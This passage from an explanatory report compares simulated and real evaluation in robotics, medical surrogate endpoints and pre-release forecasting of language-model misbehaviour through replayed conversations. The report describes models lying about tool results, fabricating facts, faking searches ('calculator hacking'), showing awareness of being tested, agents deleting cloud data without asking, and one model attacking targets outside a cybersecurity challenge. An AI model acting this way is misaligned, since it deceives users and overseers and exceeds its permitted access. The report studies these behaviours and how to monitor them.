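| Policy 3 | 56% | 44% | 30% | 28% |
| Rank correlation | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
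| Pearson correlation | | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1 |
| MMRV | | 0.027 | 0.133 | 0 |
| Average error in level | | −14 points | −19 points | −33 points |

Simulator X reverses policies 2 and 3, which are only four points apart on the real robot. The three policies' worst violations are 0, 0.04 and 0.04, so the MMRV, which is their mean, is 0.027. Simulator Y reverses policies 1 and 2, which are 20 points apart, and an engineer who relied on it would choose a much worse policy. The rank correlation is 0.5 for both simulators.

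Simulator Z scores perfectly on all three measures of agreement, although every policy succeeds only half as often in it as on the real robot. If the engineer's company requires a 50% success rate before shipping a robot, it would use Z's results to reject three policies that all meet the requirement on the real robot. The average error (simulated minus real success), in the bottom row of the table, shows this gap. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgical robots, reports this error alongside Pearson correlation and MMRV.

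Real simulators can also rank policies equally well while misestimating their success rates by different amounts. When Li and colleagues changed the appearance of a simulated drawer task, five versions had the same MMRV of 0.087, but the gap between simulated and real success ranged from 0.198 to 0.328.

### Recent simulators and newer policies

SIMPLER's original results were strong, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056 across six policies. But three of the six were versions of RT-1 saved at the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. Developers usually need to compare finished policies, and a simulator may be unable to do that even if it can distinguish a barely trained policy from a finished one.

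*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested SIMPLER and two other simulators with five newer policies. The researchers matched nine simulated tabletop tasks to real ones and changed the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects. The table gives the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates.

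| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | not tested | 0.40 |

VLA-Arena predicted the policies' performance very well when instructions were reworded but poorly when the lighting changed. An average across all four kinds of change hides this difference. SIMPLER's fall from 0.924 to 0.40 may be partly due to the new policies, but the tasks and the robot also differed.

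*AutoEval* (2025) gives more direct evidence that SIMPLER suits some policies better than others. The policy Open-π0 did very poorly at moving a toy eggplant to a sink in SIMPLER but had a high success rate on the real robot. The paper attributes this to remaining differences between simulation and reality that hurt some policies more than others. A developer can't correct for that by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

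Other recent results are much better. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical surroundings with a neural network that generates what the robot would see, and its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-robot tests. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, and positive but less certain correlations for opening and closing things, with fewer real trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 across three tasks and four policies. In each case, the simulator's own developers did the comparison.

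Simulator scores can correlate strongly with real-world scores and still be too high or too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on all four of its tasks, but scores were slightly higher in the simulator than in reality.

The number of policies also limits what a correlation can show. For *n* policies, the usual approximation converts *r* to ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3), and converts the ends of the interval back. This gives the following 95% intervals:

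| Result | Policies | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM, changes of layout | 5 | 0.865 | −0.07 to 0.99 |
| Habitat, tuned, path score | 9 | 0.875 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 1.00 |

With five policies, even a correlation of 0.865 is compatible with no relation. More trials of the same five make each policy's score more precise, but they don't show how a sixth policy will behave. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) has even less evidence, because it checked its simulator against reality on one task with three policies, of which two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both.

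### The drugs that suppressed arrhythmia

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, such as a laboratory value or tumour shrinkage in place of survival. A good surrogate can save years of waiting, but even a plausible one can wrongly indicate whether a treatment helps or harms.

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats, a form of arrhythmia. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to hope that they would also prevent deaths, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did. Before assigning anyone to a drug or a placebo, the investigators gave each patient a trial drug and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in about three quarters of them, and only those patients entered the comparison.

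The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Died from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Died from arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial. The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats, the surrogate, in every patient who entered the comparison, yet patients who took them were two and a half times as likely to die. Extra beats may still be a good way to identify patients at risk, but a drug that removes them does not necessarily reduce that risk.

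### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed what Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, calls the first formal definition of a surrogate. Under this definition, a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, turns this into four conditions:

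1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no further significant effect on the true outcome.

The last condition is the most demanding. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, writes it as

λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*),

where λ is the risk of the outcome at time *t*, *S* is the surrogate and *Z* is the treatment. In other words, two patients with the same surrogate value must have the same risk, whichever treatment they received. A heart drug would fail if patients with equally few extra beats died more often on the drug than off it.

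A single trial can seldom establish this. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* lists low statistical power among the main difficulties. A small trial might find no significant remaining effect only because few patients died, so a poor surrogate could pass. The condition is also strict enough to exclude a surrogate that captures most of a treatment's effect. Buyse thinks the definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about whether any measure could qualify.

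### Agreement across patients and across trials

Researchers now often combine many trials, which lets them test separately whether patients with a better surrogate value live longer and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also extend life more. The two answers can differ, as in this invented comparison of two groups of 100 cancer patients.

| | Old treatment | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
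| Patients whose tumour disappears | 20 | 40 |
| Survivors among them | 18 (90%) | 38 (95%) |
| Survivors among the other patients | 48 of 80 (60%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| All survivors | 66 | 66 |

In both groups, patients whose tumour disappears do far better than the rest. The new treatment doubles the number of tumours that disappear but saves no lives, because the additional 20 patients would have survived anyway.

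To measure agreement across trials, researchers plot each trial as one point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the true outcome on the other. They fit a line, and the trial-level *R*² is the share of the variation in the effects on the true outcome that the line explains. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviewed schemes for validating surrogates and found that each requires either a trial-level *R*² or a trial-level correlation of at least 0.6.

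*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a real case much like the invented one. Breast cancer patients with no tumour left after initial drug treatment do much better than others. But across 12 trials with nearly 12,000 patients, the trial-level *R*² between this response and survival without a further cancer event was only 0.03 (95% interval 0 to 0.25). In eight trials of drugs that target the protein HER2, however, the effect on disease-free survival predicted the effect on overall survival well (*R*² = 0.85).

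Adding patients to a trial makes its point more precise but doesn't add points. *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer* found an *R*² of 0.103 across 12 trials, but the two treatments in each trial differed by at most ten percentage points in how often the tumour disappeared. A good surrogate is also hard to detect over such a narrow range, just as a good simulator is when all the policies are about equally capable.

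The relationship between a surrogate and the outcome it predicts can also change as treatment improves. *Pathological complete response and long-term outcomes after neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* (2026) notes that newer drugs given after surgery help patients whose tumour did not disappear. These drugs improve survival but don't change the surrogate, because doctors measured it at the operation.

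### The smallest gain worth acting on

Even a moderately good surrogate can support a decision if the treatment improves it enough. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers predict, with a stated confidence, that the true outcome will improve at all. *Correlation between pathologic complete response, event-free survival/disease-free survival and overall survival* (Gogate, Ranjan and colleagues, 2023) estimated this threshold for breast-cancer surrogates that correlated moderately with the true outcome.

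The support company could calculate the same figure from past updates to its assistant. Suppose each point gained on the benchmark has come with half a point gained in real use, and 95% of updates have been within four points of that prediction. An update that gains six benchmark points should then gain three in use, but the plausible range runs from a loss of one to a gain of seven. The threshold is eight benchmark points, where the predicted gain is four and the range starts at zero. With only a few past updates, the company would be less sure of the relationship between benchmark and real-use gains, which would widen the range and raise the threshold.

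The company needs a record of updates for this calculation, because data on individual conversations can mislead it, just as data on individual patients can mislead medical researchers. Customers may be happier after short conversations mainly because easy requests take fewer messages. An update that made the assistant end every conversation after one reply would shorten the average conversation but annoy customers who have complex requests. To measure an update's effect, the company could randomly assign customers to the old or new version and compare the benchmark gain with the gain in use.

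### When developers optimise for the test

A correlation across existing systems comes from systems that developers built without much regard to the test. The benchmark can become less predictive once developers work to raise their scores, because they may find ways to do so that don't help in real use, as happened when the navigation models slid along walls.

Some adaptation to a test can make it more predictive, however. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* trained each policy briefly on simulated examples, so that unfamiliar graphics would not hide its ability. This raised REALM's average rank correlation with reality from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten examples per task worked best. With 20, the policies' weaknesses in the simulator matched their real weaknesses less well than with no extra training, probably because they had begun to memorise the simulated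 tasks.

The benchmark may also predict poorly for a new kind of system. If the company validated it on assistants that only draft replies, it has little reason to expect the same correlation for one that issues refunds, which can fail in ways the others could not. The company needs to run some real trials of the new assistant before relying on that correlation.

Those trials can correct the benchmark's results instead of replacing them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs some trials both in simulation and on the real robot, estimates the simulator's bias from the pairs, and corrects a much larger set of simulated results for that bias. The extra simulations make the estimate of real-world performance more precise, but only up to a point, because only more paired trials can reduce the uncertainty about the bias.

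If the aim is to find failures, the company can use the benchmark to decide where to look. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use failures in an easier-to-run substitute to predict failures in the target. They correct those predictions with a few target results, then use them to choose the next target tests. They found up to twice as many failures as random sampling or other adaptive methods did on the same testing budget, though in some of their experiments the target was itself a simulator.

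## Can tests before release predict an AI model's behaviour in use?

Before release, a developer can't observe how a language model behaves with real users, but it often has a large record of what users asked the previous model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used such a record to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real use. They call this method deployment simulation. Like the roboticists who ran the same policies in simulation and on a robot, they measured predictive agreement directly.

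### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model, called the candidate, write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have an AI grader label each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, which the researchers freeze.
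5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer of the support company asks about a late parcel, gets an answer from the old assistant, and writes, "So can I have my money back?" The replay stops there, and the new assistant writes the next reply. Everything before that reply comes from the real conversation, including the old assistant's answer.

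Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, including roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They tracked 11 categories of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine categories of the model's own conduct, such as lying about what its tools returned. They forecast all 20 categories for three releases, making 60 forecasts in total.

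They used only ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of these models, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from the API and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the support company built its assistant on OpenAI's API, the sample would include none of its customers' messages.

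The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered its main forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Direction is easier for large changes

The simplest check is whether the method correctly predicts whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the method with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts from conversations that earlier models handled badly. That test covers nine of the content categories, so three releases give 27 comparisons.

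| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Deployment simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

For large changes, the simulation was clearly better than the difficult prompts. Part of its lead comes from extremism, where no model failed any of the difficult prompts, so they wrongly predicted no change three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. For small changes, neither did much better than chance. A developer also can't tell before release which changes will be large.

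Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast can correlate strongly with the real rates and still add little to what the developer already knew. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates.

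### A 21-fold error

Williams and colleagues therefore also compared the simulation's forecasts with a "no change" forecast, which assumes that each rate per 100,000 replies will stay the same as under the previous model. They scored each method by the probability it gave to the number of incidents that later occurred. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). Three categories influenced that average the most.

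| | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools became three times as common, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation also predicted large falls in the other two behaviours, but both rose. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something.

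To compare errors on rare and common behaviours, the researchers use the symmetric multiplicative error. For a forecast *f* and a real rate *r*, it is

max(*f* ÷ *r*, *r* ÷ *f*).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasts of half or double the real rate both score 2. For calculator hacking, the score is 35.2 ÷ 1.7, or about 21, while a forecast of "no change" would have scored only 3.2. The formula fails if a rate is zero, so the researchers add half an incident to every count. Zero incidents in 100,000 replies then becomes about 0.5.

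The errors rank differently when measured as differences instead of ratios. The forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, but it missed 195 incidents per 100,000 replies, compared with about 34 for calculator hacking. The difference of 195 matters more to a developer that wants to know how many users will get a made-up fact, while the factor of 21 matters more to one that wants to know whether a behaviour is about to spread.

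The typical error was much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of 1.5 across the forecasts. But the largest errors were roughly ten times that, and a developer who sees an alarming forecast can't tell whether that forecast has one of these large errors.

In eight of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's real rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate more accurately than assuming no change did. It did so in three of the other nine. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation, because the first group includes only those where assuming no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

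The overall comparison is also sensitive to single numbers. The April registration gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a copying mistake that made "no change" look worse. The simulation had the better average with this mistake, though not significantly (*p* = 0.20), but "no change" had the better average once it was corrected. The team also fixed an error that had weakened the rate forecasts based on difficult prompts. The simulation still beat those forecasts, but the *p*-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. The team does not treat this result as confirmation because it made the fix after seeing the outcomes.

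### Changing one factor at a time

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it on openings from its own real conversations. They could then make two comparisons:

- **Environment fidelity:** GPT-5.4 replayed on its own openings, compared with GPT-5.4 in real use. The openings come from the same deployment, so a difference points to the software, settings or tools.
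- **Opening fidelity:** GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's openings, compared with GPT-5.4 replayed on its own. The software is the same, so a difference comes from the conversations.

As ratios, the two errors multiply:

forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ replay on own openings) × (replay on own openings ÷ real rate).

Suppose a behaviour's real rate is 30, the replay on the new model's own openings gives 10, and the original forecast was 15. The environment makes the rate three times too low and the old openings make it 1.5 times too high. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the real rate. Correcting only the openings would make the forecast worse by lowering it to 10.

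The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's, which they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because the results of a web search or the contents of a file may have changed since the original conversation. That may affect calculator hacking in particular, since it consists of misusing a tool.

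If the environment distorts two models' rates in the same way, comparing their replayed rates cancels the distortion. For harassment, replay gave a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and forecast 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which implied almost no change. The real rate rose modestly, from 56.0 to 63.4. Comparing the GPT-5.4 forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate would have wrongly suggested a fall of about a third.

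OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this comparison. It predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, will produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall, but 40% more disallowed sexual content. OpenAI flagged changes at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so in ten categories it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing had changed.

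A developer can also measure environment fidelity before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content. However, it had changed the simulation too much since GPT-5.5's release to fairly check its published forecasts for that model. Each improvement to a simulator can prevent a fair check of earlier forecasts, unless the developer keeps the old measuring procedure running long enough to check them.

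The openings matter too, though less than the environment. Within a single model's deployment, the rate of a typical category varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Changes to the standing instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.2's openings from a period of more than seven weeks, and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better. This variation means there is no single "real rate" to predict. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from a two-week window that began a week after release, and a different two weeks might have favoured a different forecast.

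### Does the model notice the replay?

A replay should be hard for a model to recognise as a test, because real users wrote the requests. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, and they searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

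| | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Says in its reasoning that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests ranged from a mathematics competition to scenarios designed to elicit scheming. The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly recognised them by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

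These rates are good evidence that replays avoid the most obvious problem with constructed tests, but they don't show that replays predict behaviour accurately. The forecast for calculator hacking used openings that were just as real, and it was still wrong by a factor of 21.

### Agents whose tools no longer exist

Replaying a coding agent's session is harder, since one session can contain hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. The researchers can't recreate all of these, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they want to forecast. Instead, they had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex.

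The simulator worked much better when it had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. In a test much like the realism win rate, a judge compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all four. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might identify the simulated ending more often.

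Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the model misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions, which suggests that the simulated tools did not distort its behaviour much.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. The judge, now based on Sol, mistook Astra's replay for the real session 42.6% of the time.

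These replays were also easier to recognise as tests. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may arise because Astra comments on tests more than other models do. OpenAI also found almost the same rate of metagaming in replays and in real use. When it excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains Astra's lead, but doesn't rule out an effect from awareness that Astra's reasoning didn't show.

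### What can outsiders check?

Only the developer has recent private conversations. To test whether outsiders could use public ones instead, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose contributors used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Predictions from the WildChat replay about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

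An average error below three is surprisingly good for conversations that old, but some of the forecasts were very poor. A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors for the six categories most closely tied to tool use, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little tool use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

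Testing with WildChat conversations revealed one failure that did not exist when people wrote them. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, and it did so at a similar rate on WildChat openings and in real use. An old conversation can still reveal a new fault if it contains the kind of request that triggers it, because the new model writes the reply.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for categories of misconduct rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The error rose more in some categories, and Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, because a grader that reads only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

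They also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, the auditing program, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Petri tests for rare and serious misconduct and WildChat mostly contains everyday chat, so both rankings may largely reflect how good each model is in general. The judge might also favour OpenAI's models, since it is one itself. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

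Nobody has compared the WildChat forecasts for the other companies' models with real use, because only those companies have the data. Outsiders would also normally reach the models through an API, which can behave differently from the public product. Sheahan and Carroll ran their OpenAI forecasts through the same safety systems as the real product.

OpenAI's main study has a similar limit, because OpenAI's staff designed it and ran it on the company's own models and data. Outsiders can read the registered forecasts and redo calculations from the published rates, but they can't inspect the conversations or count the incidents themselves. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, labels both the replays and the real conversations. If it missed half of all harassment in both, the forecast could still match the measured rate, but both would be half the true rate. Independent reviewers could check for this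 by labelling a sample of the real conversations, if OpenAI gave them access.

### New uses, changed users and rare disasters

Old conversations can't show how people will use an ability the old model lacked. If the support company's new assistant can issue refunds, the company's logs contain no conversations in which an assistant issued one. Customers may also learn that the new assistant can read photographs and start sending them. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across similar GPT-5 models don't show that the method would still work after such a change.

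Users also adapt within a conversation. The replay covers a single reply, so it can't show a customer becoming angrier with each evasive answer, or a model slowly giving in to pressure over ten messages. Simulating several turns would require a fidelity score for the simulated user too, and it did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

Rare events are hard to detect mostly because samples are too small. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding an unknown behaviour takes more than one example. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that its automated search would catch any new type of behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. To be confident of ten appearances, a behaviour must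 occur about once in 35,000 conversations. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. In a retrospective test, it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the imbalance. If 1% of conversations concern weapons, the developer could draw half of its replays from them and give each of those replays a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. This would find more failures for the same effort, provided the developer can guess which conversations are risky.

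Constructed tests can create situations that almost never occur in ordinary traffic. None of the 54,218 Codex tasks led Astra to the most serious level of misbehaviour, which involves a broader misaligned plan, but the true rate for tasks like those could still be as high as about one in 18,000. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

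## How can fidelity be scored when the deployment distribution is unknown?

Deployment simulation needs recent conversations with an earlier model. Suppose the support company is about to launch its first assistant, so it has no such conversations. It has benchmark results for models A and B, but it doesn't know what share of its customers' requests will be complex. It can still score the benchmark if it states what it assumes about future use.

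### Why the benchmark alone is not enough

Kaur's extreme case showed that a clean test result sets no limit on harm in real use unless something links the two. Similarly, a fidelity score calculated from the benchmark alone would be the same whatever customers send, so it can't be right for every possible deployment.

Mansouri and Arai (2026) turn this point into a test in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*. They group candidates (models, materials or chemical compounds) that have identical benchmark results. The benchmark settles a decision only if the same action is right for every candidate in a group. In Tox21, a public collection of toxicity tests, they grouped compounds by their results on seven tests, then checked the compounds' results on another test outside the benchmark. In 97.9% of the groups, some compounds were positive on that test and others negative. No ranking or uncertainty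 estimate based on the seven results can separate the compounds in a group, because those results are identical.

Mixed groups don't always cause many mistakes. Going by the majority in each group gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of new compounds, presumably because most groups were split very unevenly. The error rate was much higher in JARVIS, a materials database, where the benchmark recorded predictions of formation energy but the decision depended on the band gap. There, 20.3% of decisions based on the benchmark were wrong. Mansouri and Arai cut this to 0.128% by relying on the benchmark only where its evidence was clear and using the measured band gap for the other materials, about 97.5% of the total. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from measuring the right property.

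A correct assumption can substitute for a measurement. In one simulation, the benchmark evidence settled the decision for 16.1% of candidates. Adding a true formula linking the measured property to the hidden one raised that to 97.0%. The support company can't yet measure real use, so it needs to choose from several possible assumptions.

### A named stand-in

The simplest assumption is that future use will resemble something the company can already observe. NASA made this assumption when it used an Apollo 16 core to represent polar soil, and OpenAI's researchers made it when they replayed public WildChat conversations in place of private ones.

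The company could use last year's customer emails, half of which were complex, as a proxy for deployment. The benchmark's total variation distance from the emails is 0.3, and reweighting the benchmark results to match them predicts a success rate of 70% for A and 75% for B. The company could instead use chat logs from a similar company, where 25% of requests were complex. The distance is then 0.05, and A has the higher predicted success rate, at 80% compared with 77.5% for B.

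Neither stand-in is clearly better. The emails come from the right customers, but people may ask an instant assistant simple questions that they wouldn't bother to email. The chat logs come from the right medium, but from different customers. The company should therefore report a distance of "0.3 from last year's emails" rather than "0.3 from real use", and ideally also report the distance from the chat logs.

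### A range of plausible mixes

If the company doesn't trust any single stand-in, it can calculate results for every mix it considers plausible. Let *w* be the share of complex requests. A succeeds on 90% of simple requests and 50% of complex ones, and B on 80% and 70%, so their overall success rates are

A = 0.9 − 0.4*w* and B = 0.8 − 0.1*w*.

If *w* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, A's success rate lies between 58% and 82%, and B's between 72% and 78%. The benchmark's distance from real use lies between 0 and 0.6. B's success rate depends much less on the mix, which is useful to know even before the company learns the mix.

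To choose between the models, the company should look at the range of the difference between their scores, not at whether their ranges overlap. A's lead runs from +4 points to −14 and changes sign when a third of requests are complex, so the benchmark doesn't settle the choice. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026) similarly concludes that a report scoring one part of a system cannot certify the better of two systems if its interval for the difference crosses zero. If the company could rule out shares of complex requests below 0.4, A would score between 58% and 74% and B between 72% and 76%. Those ranges overlap, but B would lead by at least two points at every remaining mix.

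The company therefore only needs to know whether *w* is above or below a third. If the true share is 60%, a random sample of 50 customer requests would usually be enough, because the margin of error is about 14 points.

The range depends on its endpoints, which are a matter of judgment. Like reweighting, it also assumes that the success rate for each type of request holds in real use.

### Requests the benchmark lacks

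Customers will also send requests that resemble nothing in the benchmark, such as photographs of damaged parcels. If the benchmark covers a share *c* of real use and the success rate on that share is *p*, then

*cp* ≤ overall success ≤ *cp* + (1 − *c*).

The lower limit assumes the model fails on everything the benchmark lacks, and the upper limit assumes it always succeeds there. If the benchmark covers 80% of use and model A succeeds on 66% of that share, A's overall success rate lies between 52.8% and 72.8%. The range is always as wide as the share of use the benchmark lacks, so adding more items of the kinds it already contains will not narrow it.

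Even a small missing share can affect the choice of model. If B succeeds on 74% of the covered requests, its overall success rate is between 59.2% and 79.2%. B's 8-point lead on the covered 80% of requests adds 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 points to its overall lead, but the missing 20% could change the difference by 20 points in either direction. B is certain to be better overall only if the benchmark misses less than about 7.4% of use. At that share, B's lead on the covered requests equals the most it could lose on the missing ones, since 8 × (1 − 0.074) ≈ 100 × 0.074.

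The company can narrow the range by making more assumptions. For example, if it assumes that A does no better on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones, the upper limit falls from 72.8% to 66%. The 80% coverage figure is also an assumption, and nobody can check it from the benchmark, but a small pilot would help. If 20 of the first 100 pilot requests fit none of the benchmark's categories, 80% is a reasonable estimate, at least for customers like those in the pilot.

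### The worst case within a set distance

Distributionally robust evaluation finds a model's worst result over all distributions within some distance of the benchmark. The company has to choose that distance, called the radius, and decide what may vary.

Suppose the radius is a total variation distance of 0.4 and the weight on every benchmark item may vary. The worst distribution moves 40% of the total weight from items the model gets right to items it gets wrong. A then falls from 82% to 42%, and B from 78% to 38%. Every model loses 40 points, so this kind of worst case can never change the ranking. If only the mix of simple and complex requests may vary, A falls to 66% and B to 74%, and the company learns that A is the riskier choice.

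Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, set the radius by the size of a group. The evaluator picks some attributes *Z*, such as age or the length of a prompt, and a minimum share α. The score is the highest average failure rate in any group that is defined by those attributes and makes up at least a share α of the data:

*W*(α) = max over such groups *Q* of E_Q[μ(*Z*)],

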